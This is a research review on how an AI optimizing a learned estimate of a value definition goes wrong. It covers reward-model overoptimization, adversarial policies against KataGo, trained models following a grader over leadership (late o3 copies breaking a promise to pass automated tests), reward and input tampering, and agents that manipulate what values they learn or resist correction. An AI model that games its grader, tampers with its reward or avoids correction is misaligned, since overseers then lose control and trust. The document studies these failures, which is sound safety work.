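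Picking the highest-scoring of n outputs avoids this failure for heavy-tailed scores whose tail falls at least as fast as e^(−x^θ) for some θ > 0. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that the average top score then grows no faster than a power of log n. The chosen output may still be worth no more than a random one, because this bound applies only to the score.

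Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of two open reward models. One model's scores for 16,000 texts from a chat model were approximately normally distributed, and overall the evidence suggested light tails. Gui and colleagues found that, in real pools of 32 answers per question, selecting the top-rated answer rarely backfired, and only in programming tasks.

Tests like these are encouraging, but they are weak evidence about a wider search. Gui and colleagues prove that if two estimators differ only in how good their top fraction δ of options really is, picking the best of N options gives average results that differ by at most N × δ times the range of values. With 500 options, a flaw that affects only the top millionth can change the average result by at most 0.05% of the range. An AI that picks from a million options has a 63% chance of picking one from that top millionth.

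### When the error depends on the value

The favourable results for light tails assume that the size of the error is independent of how good the plan is. Kwa and colleagues give an example that shows why this assumption matters. Let D be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If every plan has a normal error with standard deviation 2, a plan with an estimate of 10 is worth 2 on average, and one with an estimate of 20 is worth 4. Now suppose the estimator becomes perfect for all plans with D above 1 or below −1, while the other errors stay the same. The only plausible way to get an estimate of 10 is then a large error on a mediocre plan, so the AI's choice will almost certainly be worth at most 1. Improving the estimator made the AI's choice worse because the best plans no longer have errors that could raise their estimates.

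Differences in spread have a similar effect. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, consider a reward model that gives correct answers normally distributed scores with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and wrong answers scores with μ_w and σ_w. If correct answers have the higher mean but wrong ones the larger spread, picking the top score helps at first and then does harm. The top scores of the two groups draw level at roughly

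n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²)

With standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, a difference in means of 1 gives an n* of about 7, and a difference of 2 gives about 3,000. Flawed plans might well have the larger spread if many of them are strange and the network's estimates of them are uncertain. Gui and colleagues simulated a case in which the worst options had the noisiest scores. Strong selection led to worse results than random choice, including in one case where the estimator had a rank accuracy of 0.83.

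An estimator can also go wrong without noise, by leaving something out. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth studies cases where different good things compete for the same resources. Suppose a world's true value is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty, neither can be negative, and resources limit them to 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. An agent that measures only happiness will end up with x at about 4.25 and y at 0. This lowers the total from 6 if the agent began with 3 of each, but raises it slightly from 4 if it began with 2 of each. The error is largest where the agent has traded away the most beauty, so it is far from independent of the true value. Neth argues that optimizing such a measure eventually makes the world worse than it was at the start if some neglected feature initially contributes so much that nothing could make up for losing it.

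A reviewer of Thomas and Kwa's essay doubts that independent noise is a good model of the cases people worry about. A measure usually tracks the goal in ordinary circumstances but not elsewhere. For instance, a judge may rate ordinary research proposals well but misjudge one that contains superhumanly clever manipulation. The same seems true of D. The tail results are most useful for showing how little it takes for strong selection to fail. They don't establish that a particular estimator's errors are of the harmless kind.

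### Better estimates and wider searches

Yudkowsky expects the AI's estimate to converge on the formal definition as the AI becomes more advanced. Evidence and better reasoning would gradually remove the cases where the estimate is too high, leaving only those where the definition departs from human values. But a more capable AI also searches more options, and the more options it searches, the more it is likely to overrate the one with the highest estimate.

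Yudkowsky's expectation holds up well if the errors are normally distributed. Going from a million options to a trillion raises the average largest error only from 4.9 to about 7.1 standard deviations, and the AI can make up for this by reducing its errors by about a third. But if the chance of an error larger than x falls as 1/x³ for large x, the same increase in options makes the largest error about 100 times as large, so the AI would have to reduce its errors by 99%.

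Rare blind spots are also a problem. In the earlier example, one plan in 1,000 was odd. If the AI reduced this to one in 100,000, its average accuracy would hardly change, but a search of a million plans would still include about ten odd ones. The AI has to find its blind spots faster than it widens its search, and its average accuracy is a poor guide to whether it is doing so.

A capable AI can reduce this problem by using a quick estimator to narrow a million plans down to a hundred and then studying those hundred carefully. One commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* recommends this approach, with most of the effort spent trying to show that the leading option is worse than it looks. Selection concentrates error in the top-ranked plans, so checking them carefully helps, provided that the checks don't share the quick estimator's mistakes. If the quick estimator missed the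 flaw in the hospital plan because it learned from short deliberations, a slower study that relied on the same deliberations would probably miss it too.

So Yudkowsky is right that the AI's estimates for any fixed list of plans should improve as it learns more about D. Whether the gap also shrinks for the plan it chooses depends on how likely very large errors are and how quickly the AI corrects its errors in unfamiliar cases.

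### Uncertainty about D as a protection

Knowing that it is uncertain about D is not enough to make an AI avoid plans it can't evaluate, though avoiding them would be a real protection. An agent that maximizes expected value compares plans only by their average value across the possibilities. In the hospital example, the AI estimated a 40% chance of a serious flaw, but it still chose the hospital plan, with an expected value of 0.66, over the safe clinics, with 0.6.

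Demski makes a similar point about an agent that has several hypotheses about what its goal is. Suppose it gives 40% to one account of D and 30% to each of two others. A plan that scores 0 on the most likely account and 1 on both of the others has an expected value of 0.6, so it beats a plan that scores 0.55 on all three. An account needs more than half of the probability to be sure of any influence. Demski expects such conflicts mainly among unusual plans, because the accounts all fit the same data and so agree about ordinary ones. Unusual plans also far outnumber ordinary ones, so a strong search will probably find some that score extremely high under a few of the accounts.

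Armstrong replied that the worst case is unlikely if losing any one important thing would be very bad under each account, since few plans with such a loss would then score well. Another commenter suggested that the AI should ask people whenever a plan scores very badly under a plausible account. Demski agreed that the AI would investigate, but pointed out that investigating eventually stops helping. The remaining accounts may differ only in ways that no available evidence can settle, and the AI then has to act on a mixture of them.

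Designers could make the AI averse to risk, so that it marks down any plan whose value it is unsure of. The AI would then depend on its measure of uncertainty, and Yudkowsky warns that a strong search will find the plans for which that measure is too low. Extreme caution might avoid this, but an AI that cautious may never act. Its programmers would then be tempted to switch off the caution in cases that look safe, and the search would find any plans they had wrongly counted as safe.

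Uncertainty about D offers even less protection against faults in the definition. An AI that is unsure what D favours has reason to listen when people object, but if D favours giving everyone heroin, the AI will stop listening once it is sure of this. Making D so obscure that the AI could never learn more about it would not help, because the AI could not learn about D from people's objections either.

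### When taking the highest estimate is right

Armstrong has argued that maximizing an imperfect measure is sometimes the best thing to do. In *All I know is Goodhart*, he writes the true goal as the measure plus an unknown difference, W. If every possible W is exactly as likely as its opposite, the differences cancel out, and any policy's expected value equals its score on the measure. An agent that knows nothing else should therefore maximize the measure.

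This is consistent with the Bayesian correction. When W is symmetric in this way, the agent has no reason to think its high estimates are too high, so they need no further correction. Raw estimates from a noisy estimator don't meet this condition, because the high ones are predictably too high.

Armstrong adds that people who worry about Goodhart's law usually know more than this. In a nail factory that counts straight pieces of metal, for example, they expect an agent that maximizes the count to produce far fewer real nails. An agent given this information can rule out every W that would make the maximizing policy better than some default policy, and it will then no longer simply maximize the count. One commenter doubts that this helps much, because the agent can switch to a very different policy that scores nearly as well and that it hasn't been warned about.

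In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong (2019) looks for the kind of knowledge that would justify the worry. A comment on the essay illustrates his argument with a row of slot machines, only one of which pays. A player who can't see the results should keep choosing the machine most likely to pay. No other strategy has a higher expected value, even though this one looks reckless. Armstrong then lists reasons why goals that matter to people are different, including diminishing returns. Suppose an AI gives 60% to one account of D and 40% to another, and must divide a budget between them. If value is proportional to money, it should spend everything on the first account, for an expected value of 0.6. If value grows as the square root of the money, it should spend about 69% on the first and 31% on the second, for an expected value of 0.72.

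Armstrong's argument is sound, and it explains why the option with the highest estimate can be overrated and still be the best available choice. But the argument takes the agent's probabilities as given, and a wide search tends to find the options for which those probabilities are wrong.

Turner would avoid the problem by not searching for the highest-rated plan. He estimates that he usually considers three plans at most, which supports his approach because the average disappointment from three equally good options is 0.85 standard deviations, compared with 4.86 from a million. An AI that thinks of a few sensible plans and compares them gives its estimator far fewer chances to be badly wrong. Quantilizers also select less strongly for overrated options, because they choose at random from the top fraction of a trusted source of options.

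The number of plans an AI explicitly compares can understate how much selection has taken place, though. If reinforcement learning has trained the plan generator over millions of attempts to suggest plans that score highly, that training was already a wide search, and the generator's three plans may all contain the errors that the search favoured. Turner's agent is safer only to the extent that its plans come from somewhere other than the estimator it uses to judge them.

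## Experiments in which the definition is known and the estimator is learned

Nobody has built an agent that pursues an uncomputable definition of values, so nobody has measured how the estimation gap grows as such an agent searches harder. The closest experiments replace D with something simpler, such as the scores of a large network or the outcome of a board game, and test how well a learned estimate of it stays accurate under more search.

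### A large network in the place of D

Human judgments are expensive, so researchers can't easily check what people would think of every output that a reward model rates highly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this problem by replacing people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and treating its scores as the truth. This gold model corresponds to D. They used its scores to label the better answer in pairs of answers from a language model, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. The smaller models correspond to D̂.

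Gao and colleagues next selected answers that a small model rated highly and used the gold model to measure their true value. They used best-of-n sampling, which takes the highest-rated of n answers, and reinforcement learning. With both methods, the gold score rose at first, then fell, while the small model's ratings kept rising.

They measured the amount of selection by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the selected outputs and the language model's original behaviour. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d grows very slowly with n. The gain in gold score fitted these curves:

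Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how much selection helps at first, and β reflects how quickly errors undo that gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose the curve's form after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

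A small change in β can make a large difference to how much search is safe. The table shows the gain in standard deviations of the gold score, using invented coefficients with α = 1 in both columns.

| Answers to choose from | Gain if β = 0.2 | Gain if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 1.25 | 1.84 |
| 1 million | 1.02 | 2.30 |
| 1 billion | 0.50 | 2.47 |
| 1 trillion | −0.17 | 2.50 |

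The best number of answers is about 1,400 in the first column and about 200 billion in the second. (The rows from a million down go beyond anything Gao and colleagues tested.)

Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall, because they would only slow the rise. Gao and colleagues think most of the fall comes from answers unlike those in the training data. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of failure extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the small model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

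β fell smoothly as reward models got larger. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four times as much data gave a substantial improvement, but four passes through the same data were no better than one pass.

A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, because its answers were better to begin with. But the gold score peaked at almost the same d for both, and the difference between the rating and the gold score was also about the same. This is weak evidence against the worry that a more capable AI will exploit its estimator faster. However, Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, and they considered their models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They warned that the curves might not hold for models that can.

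Penalizing KL divergence during reinforcement learning, a common precaution, didn't help much either. It had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues suspected that this result depended on their training settings.

The rise and fall doesn't require a separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms train a language model on preference comparisons without one, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these algorithms, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. Correcting for the models' preference for long answers didn't remove the problem and may have made it worse. So an AI might still overoptimize its estimate of D even if that estimate is spread through its whole network, with no identifiable estimator.

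These experiments isolate the estimation gap unusually well. Gao and colleagues note that their set-up omits a second source of error, the mismatch between the labels and what people intend, which corresponds to D − V. The gold score can therefore fall only because D̂ departs from D.

In another respect, the set-up is much easier than the real problem. The gold model can score any answer in a moment, so the small models learned from correct values of D, on the same sort of answers they would later rate. For the hospital plan, this would mean training the network on thousands of verdicts from completed million-year deliberations. The small models went wrong even with that advantage, so an estimator that can learn only from month-long deliberations will probably go wrong sooner.

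One remedy is for developers to interrupt reinforcement learning, collect new labels on the AI's latest outputs, and train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated that doing this k times over a total distance d should raise the final gold score by βd log k, assuming that the coefficients stay the same and that distances add up. But each round needs new labels from the gold model, and nobody can get equivalent labels from a million-year verdict.

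### What more comparisons can buy

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and the reward models that learn from it have 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. For each reward model, they tried many values of n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached.

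This peak grew roughly as the square root of log M. For the smallest reward model, that curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log M itself and 57.1% for a straight line in M. When Aouad and colleagues made the comparisons noisy, log M fit slightly better than its square root. The exact formula is therefore less certain than the general finding that each further gain requires many times more data.

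They also proved a limit on the gain in a simplified model, where each answer's true value is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If K is the allowed KL divergence and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question, the average gain is at most

σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The second term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and, in this model, give no information about any others. The AI therefore can't do better, on average, than the best of the relevant answers among those 2M. The best of N normal draws is about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean, so if every answer is relevant, the limit is 3.9σ for a thousand comparisons and 5.4σ for a million.

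The formula also suggests how widely to search. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in step with log(pM). Since K is about log n − 1 for best-of-n sampling, the number of options an AI considers should grow no faster than the number of relevant comparisons behind its estimator. By this reasoning, an AI that got a thousand times more computing power but no new training data would have no good reason to consider a thousand times more plans.

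For a million-year verdict, the formula sets too low a limit on the gain. Nobody can supply a comparison labelled by D, so M is zero and the limit is zero too. But the model leaves out other sources of knowledge about D, such as shorter deliberations.

### Several estimators with the same blind spot

Instead of relying on one network, designers could train several and average their estimates. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse how much protection this gives. If each of J networks has errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between the errors of two networks is ρ, the error of the average estimate has variance

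σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

If the networks' errors are uncorrelated, averaging more networks shrinks the variance of the averaged error towards zero. If the errors have a positive correlation ρ, the variance can't fall below ρσ², where σ is the standard deviation of each network's error. For example, when σ is 0.2, averaging ten networks with uncorrelated errors reduces the standard deviation to 0.06. With a correlation of 0.5, ten networks reduce it only to 0.148, and a thousand to 0.141.

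Disagreement among the networks doesn't warn the AI of errors they all share. The expected disagreement is σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J, which measures only the errors that the networks don't share. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the networks' scores can reveal a shared error. If every network overrates some plans by 0.3, the scores look exactly as they would if those plans really were better by 0.3. For example, the hospital plan is worth 0.3, but ten networks that all learned from deliberations of a few months at most might all score it 0.9. An AI that took their agreement as a sign of reliability would be especially confident in that score.

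Real reward models share many of their errors. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four of them were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. In another, a small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for about 37% of the problems. The answer with the highest average rating from five reward models was correct for 10%, and the answer rated highest by the most promising single reward model was correct for 7.5%. Averaging all five was 2.8 percentage points better than using one at random, and it clearly reduced how much the chosen answers were overrated. More elaborate rules, such as using the lowest rating or subtracting a penalty for disagreement, did not reliably beat the plain average. These comparisons are rough because only about 3% of the language model's answers were correct.

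Afrin and Shihab cite Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that ensembles help more when their members already differ before reward-model training. Even then, all members shared some failures. This favours building an estimator of D from networks with different origins.

To detect a shared error, researchers need evidence about quality from outside the ensemble. A stronger judge can provide some, but random errors in that judge's scores look like an error that the whole ensemble shares. Two outside judges solve this if their errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's, but the method needs a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab tried to derive a guarantee about the errors from 80 pairs of answers, and the result was too loose to rule anything out. They estimated that a useful guarantee would take about 100,000 pairs, even for arithmetic, where anyone can look up the right answer.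 Two people who have each thought about the hospital plan for a month would both miss the same flaw, so they are not independent judges of the million-year verdict.

### The value of a position in Go

The board game Go comes closer to the situation of an AI that can't evaluate its own goal. The rules determine who would win from any position if both players played perfectly. A program could in principle compute this by following every possible continuation, but the computation is intractable because a full-size board has about 2 × 10^170 legal positions. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, estimates the chance of winning from a position with a value network trained on the results of its games against itself. Before each move, KataGo also searches through likely continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches.

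KataGo is far better than any human player, which is evidence that an agent can pursue an intractable goal through a learned estimate. Christiano made a similar argument about people who pursue goals they can't evaluate. But Go differs from D in that each game ends after a few hundred moves and the rules then determine who won. If the network overrates a certain kind of position, KataGo's search for high estimates will lead it there, and the games it loses will provide data to correct the mistake.

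This process corrected the mistakes that came up in KataGo's own style of play, but left others. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes attackers trained against a fixed copy of KataGo and rewarded only for beating it. The most successful attack gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe, and then surrounds and captures the ring. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and could still beat it when KataGo used up to 10 million search visits per move. The attack also worked against other strong programs. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned it well enough to beat several of them without a computer's help.

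KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from such attacks to its training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested this defence and two others: repeating the cycle of attack and retraining many times, and replacing the network with one of a different design. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but new attackers beat all three. One won 56% of its games against the retrained KataGo at 65,536 visits per move, using a larger, oblong ring. That is well below the original attack's success rate, so the extra training seems to have made the weakness harder to exploit. But KataGo had apparently learned to recognize particular rings rather than learning the general principle that a ring can be captured.

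KataGo had played an enormous number of games against itself, each with an exact result, and still had a blind spot that a person could learn to exploit. This is troubling because an estimator of D would have no exact results to learn from. But an opponent found KataGo's blind spot, and KataGo's own search did not lead it there in ordinary play. An AI that chooses among plans may have no opponent who wants it to fail, in which case most of its blind spots might never matter.

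How reassuring this is depends on where the plans come from. Each attacker was a network that learned, over many attempts, to play moves that led KataGo to make mistakes. A plan generator that learns to get high ratings from a fixed estimator of D is in much the same position. More search when choosing a plan might not help, since even 10 million visits per move did not protect KataGo.

### Whether models side with their grader

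In the experiments so far, the researchers chose what the system would optimize. A separate question is whether a model trained with an estimator learns to optimize for the estimator's output or for what the designers wanted it to measure. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguish the two aims by changing what a model believes about its grader.

Højmark and colleagues train two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the automated grader prefers one way of writing code and the company's leadership prefers another. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. Both copies then do ordinary programming tasks, and the difference in their code shows whose preference they follow. The researchers avoid putting the claims about preferences in the prompt because a capable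 model might disbelieve them or realize it was being tested.

The documents have to set two parties against each other, because models generalize from one party to another. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style. It concluded that the leadership must approve of complying with the law, so it adopted the style.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They had trained one to please graders, one to please users and one to please the company's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right target each time. On three other tests, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weaker training and to the original model's leaning towards the grader.

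They then applied the method to four saved copies of OpenAI's o3, from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. On average across 14 programming tests, later copies followed the grader more strongly than earlier ones, whether it conflicted with the user, the leadership or European law. The increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. The copies' behavior changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

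A further test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means and the leadership wanted honesty. The other set swapped these two goals.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
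|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In one example, the late model recalled that the leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that a grader running automatic tests would fail it unless it completed the task, made the promise and broke it.

This is the best evidence so far that training on an estimate can produce an agent that pursues the estimate. The grader corresponds to D̂ and the leadership's wishes to D. Late in training, the model had information about both and usually followed the grader. Training a model specifically to cheat on tests strengthened this tendency. On one coding feature, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, another open model.

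Several differences limit what this implies about an AI whose goal is a formal definition. The o3 copies had no training meant to make them care about the leadership's wishes, whereas designers would presumably try to make the AI care about D. The leadership's wishes were also simple to carry out. An AI that wanted to follow D would have to guess what D favours, and much of its evidence would come from D̂, so aiming at D would be harder to distinguish from aiming at D̂. The method also can't distinguish a model that wants high grades for their own sake from one that seeks them for another purpose. For example, an AI that aimed at D might please its grader because it expected its designers to change its goal otherwise.

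The tendency can be specific to situations that look like graded tasks. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, describes an experiment in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on tasks that were easy to cheat at. The model cheated often, but it behaved no worse than the ordinary version on questions unrelated to cheating or grading. For instance, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. It misbehaved on such questions only when the prompt mentioned a grade and the model could see a grader. An AI that pursues D might likewise accept an upgrade in ordinary work but refuse it when it thought someone was scoring its answers, so the result of the better-estimator test would depend on the setting.

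### How quickly such a motive could spread

The o3 results show a trend but don't explain its speed. The Price equation, which *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* applies to reinforcement learning, offers a way to calculate it. In its simplest form, the change in how common a trait is over one round of selection is

Cov(w, t) / w̄

where t is 1 for attempts that show the trait and 0 for the others, w is how strongly selection favours an attempt, and w̄ is the average of w. If a fraction f of attempts have the trait, the covariance is f(1 − f) times the difference in average w between attempts with the trait and attempts without it.

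In the earlier example, reasoning about the estimator earned only 0.015 more reward on average than reasoning about D. If the averages are 0.815 and 0.800, and each round of training reproduces attempts in proportion to their reward, the ratio of estimator-reasoning to D-reasoning grows by about 1.9% per round. If 1% of attempts start out reasoning about the estimator, half of them will do so after about 250 rounds. Real training algorithms differ in detail, but the example shows how a slight advantage can add up over a long run.

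In the simulations in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, the Price equation closely tracked how common a trait became, for many combinations of its initial frequency and its correlation with reward. The experiments on small language models cover traits in a model's internal activity as well as in its output, which matters because a model can take its grader into account without writing about it. Højmark and colleagues cite monitoring of Claude Opus 4.8 that found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt never mentioned grading and the model never wrote about it.

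*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* presents a framework with a similar purpose, Trait Selection Decomposition, which Apollo Research developed with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test competing explanations of a trend like the one in o3. The team has checked it on several training set-ups and models.

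Equations like these apply to any training that rewards some attempts more than others, including training on an estimate of D. Designers could use them to learn early that reasoning about the estimator was becoming more common, if someone had found a reliable way to detect such reasoning. Even with that warning, training would still not reward following D in the cases where the estimator disagrees with it.

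## Whether the agent has reason to tamper with its estimator

If an AI wants high estimates and can edit its own software, it could make the estimator return 1 for everything instead of finding plans that merit high estimates. This is an example of tampering, which means changing the estimator or its inputs to get a higher estimate rather than a more accurate one.

Whether an agent gains from such an edit depends on which estimator it uses to score the future that follows. Let f₀ be the AI's present network, let f_h be whichever network it has installed in a possible future h, and let P(h | a) be the probability of that future if the AI takes action a. A reward maximizer chooses the action with the highest value of

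Σ_h P(h | a) × f_h(h)

An observation-utility agent, a design that Daniel Dewey described in 2011, chooses the action with the highest value of

Σ_h P(h | a) × f₀(h)

The reward maximizer makes the edit because f_h would then return 1. The observation-utility agent can predict this just as well, but its formula doesn't include that number. It leaves the network alone because, after the edit, every plan would look equally good and it would choose at random.

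### Foreseeing what the edit would do

Using the present estimator is not enough. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, imagine a chess program that submits its moves as text. It discovers a bug that lets it submit a command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. They ask which kinds of agent would use the bug.

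A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then. An ignorant agent scores the future with its present function, but assumes it will keep choosing as it does now, however it modifies itself. A realistic agent also uses its present function, but correctly predicts how its modified self would behave. The table applies these definitions to an AI that acts for ten years. Its present network scores a year of well-chosen plans at 0.9 and a year of random plans at 0.3.

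| Agent | Scores the future with | Expects later choices to come from | Total if it keeps the network | Total if it edits the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The network installed at the time | Either network | 9 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present network | The present network | 9 | 9 |
| Realistic | The present network | The network installed at the time | 9 | 3 |

Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of each row. For a hedonistic agent, switching to a utility function that always returns 1 is an optimal policy. In the worst case, its only remaining goal is to survive and keep receiving that score, which could make it hard to stop. An ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification, so it may wreck itself by accident. A realistic agent may still rewrite its code, for example to run faster, but the modified agent will do as well by the original utility function as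 the original agent would have.

Hibbard reached a similar conclusion in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), for an agent that modifies itself only if it expects a strict gain. That rule would also restrain an ignorant agent, because the agent leaves itself unchanged when the options tie. The 2016 theorem is stronger because it holds however a realistic agent breaks ties.

The theorem covers only changes to the utility function, and it requires the agent to know which of its actions modify the agent itself. A realistic chess agent could still tamper with the chessboard program so that it reports wins that never happened. A realistic agent also protects a mistaken utility function as firmly as a correct one. If its designers meant the function to improve with learning, the agent may modify itself to stop learning, which is the problem Hibbard found with agents that delete their own updates.

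### A reward function that people correct

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies agents whose reward function changes while they work. In its running example, an agent on a small grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks. The user corrects the function if the agent walks past. The agent can also step on squares that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1.

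| How the agent plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| It maximizes the reward it will actually receive | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| It uses the present reward function and allows for how a change would affect its later choices | Avoids the user and the squares, and collects rocks |
| It uses the present reward function and plans as if that function would never change | Neither avoids the user nor touches the squares, and ends up collecting diamonds |
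| It treats the intended reward function as an unknown fact | Goes to the user as soon as possible to learn it, then collects diamonds |

The agent in the second row is the realistic agent, which does harm here because its starting function was wrong. The agent in the third row is easier to correct because it falsely assumes that its later choices will follow its current function, so it has no motive to prevent the correction. An AI built this way would let its designers retrain its network, but it also wouldn't protect the network from accidents or hold back from an irreversible plan that next year's network might rate as bad.

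The agent in the fourth row corresponds to an AI that aims at D. It can't tamper with its goal, because the goal is a fact it is trying to find out. It can also plan ahead for what it might learn. Its weakness is that learning about D requires a rule for how likely people are to say various things if D has a given value. Since nobody observes D, the agent can't learn this rule from data, and the designers have to write it. If they forget to allow for answers that the agent has manipulated, it will treat those answers as ordinary evidence about D. The agent may also be too eager for good evidence. For example, Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates its user.

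The arguments for these designs use causal diagrams. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a chain of cause and effect runs from its actions, through that thing, to whatever it is maximizing. Each design removes some of these chains, but only under certain assumptions, one of which is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption fails if other people can read the function, since the agent might then change the function to convince them that it will cooperate. An AI whose designers inspect its estimator could have the same reason to change the estimator, even if it had no interest in a higher estimate.

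An agent could also tamper with the estimator's inputs instead of the estimator itself. In a second version of the grid, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds over its camera lens. Similarly, an estimator of D takes descriptions of plans as input, and if the AI writes them, it could describe the hospital plan in a way that hides the flaw, without altering the network. One remedy, which goes back to Hibbard, is to score the agent's own beliefs about the world instead of its camera images, since an agent that has covered its lens with pictures knows there are no diamonds behind them. This works only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly, and an AI's beliefs about a novel plan may be as unlike the estimator's training data as the plan is.

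### Choosing whom to ask

An AI that can't touch its estimator's code can still influence what the estimator learns. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that learn a reward function and pursue it at the same time. Such an agent expects to score

V = Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R(h)

Here π is the agent's way of acting, h is a complete history of what the agent does and sees, and P(R | h) is the probability its learning process assigns to reward function R after that history.

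In their example, a child asks one parent for career advice and accepts the answer as final. The child will score 10 if banking is the right career but only 1 if medicine is, because success in medicine is harder. The child knows that the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor", so asking the mother is worth 10, asking the father is worth 1, and the child asks the mother. Suppose that asking her lowers the score by 1 point. By the banker's standard, asking her scores 9 and asking the father scores 10. By the doctor's standard, the scores are 0 and 1. Asking the mother is worse by both standards, but the child still does it, because the choice of parent also determines which standard applies, and 9 by the banker's standard is more than 1 by the doctor's.

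An AI that could choose which of two panels supplies the labels for its next network would be in the child's position. It would favour the panel that is easier to please, and might give up something else it values to get that panel.

An agent can also influence which values it learns by choosing not to ask about them. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, describes an agent that gives a 50% chance to the view that only cakes are valuable and 50% to the view that only deaths are. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it has worked out that its programmers would answer "cake" if asked. If it asks, it will bake one cake, for a score of 1. It chooses not to ask, because it will then remain undecided and cause three deaths, for a score of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The agent already knows the answer, but its learning rule changes its values only when somebody gives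 that answer.

In a small simulation by Armstrong and colleagues, where both parents would have said "doctor", the learning agent avoided them and went straight for the banker's money. The agent estimated that this was worth 4.9, but it was worth −0.1 under the correct reward function. An agent with a repaired learning process went for the stethoscope and scored 0.9.

Good's theorem suggests that rational agents should welcome free information. London and Mohseni (2025) prove a counterpart for values in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*. Under broad conditions, pausing to refine one's values has strictly positive expected utility. Armstrong's agents show that no such result can cover every learning process, so an AI may not want to learn about D even if learning about D would be useful.

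### Choosing when to stop

Selective stopping can raise an estimate even if every answer is honest. Suppose the AI asks up to three advisers, in turn, whether a plan is good, and the estimator returns the share who say yes. The AI initially considers every level of approval among advisers equally likely. If it always asked all three, the estimate would average 0.5. If it instead stops as soon as more than half of those it has asked have said yes, the average rises to about 0.61, because a yes from the first adviser ends the questioning with an estimate of 1.

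| Answers | Probability | Share saying yes | Bayesian estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| No, yes, yes | 1/12 | 2/3 | 3/5 |
| No, yes, no | 1/12 | 1/3 | 2/5 |
| No, no, yes | 1/12 | 1/3 | 2/5 |
| No, no, no | 1/4 | 0 | 1/5 |
| Average | | 0.61 | 0.50 |

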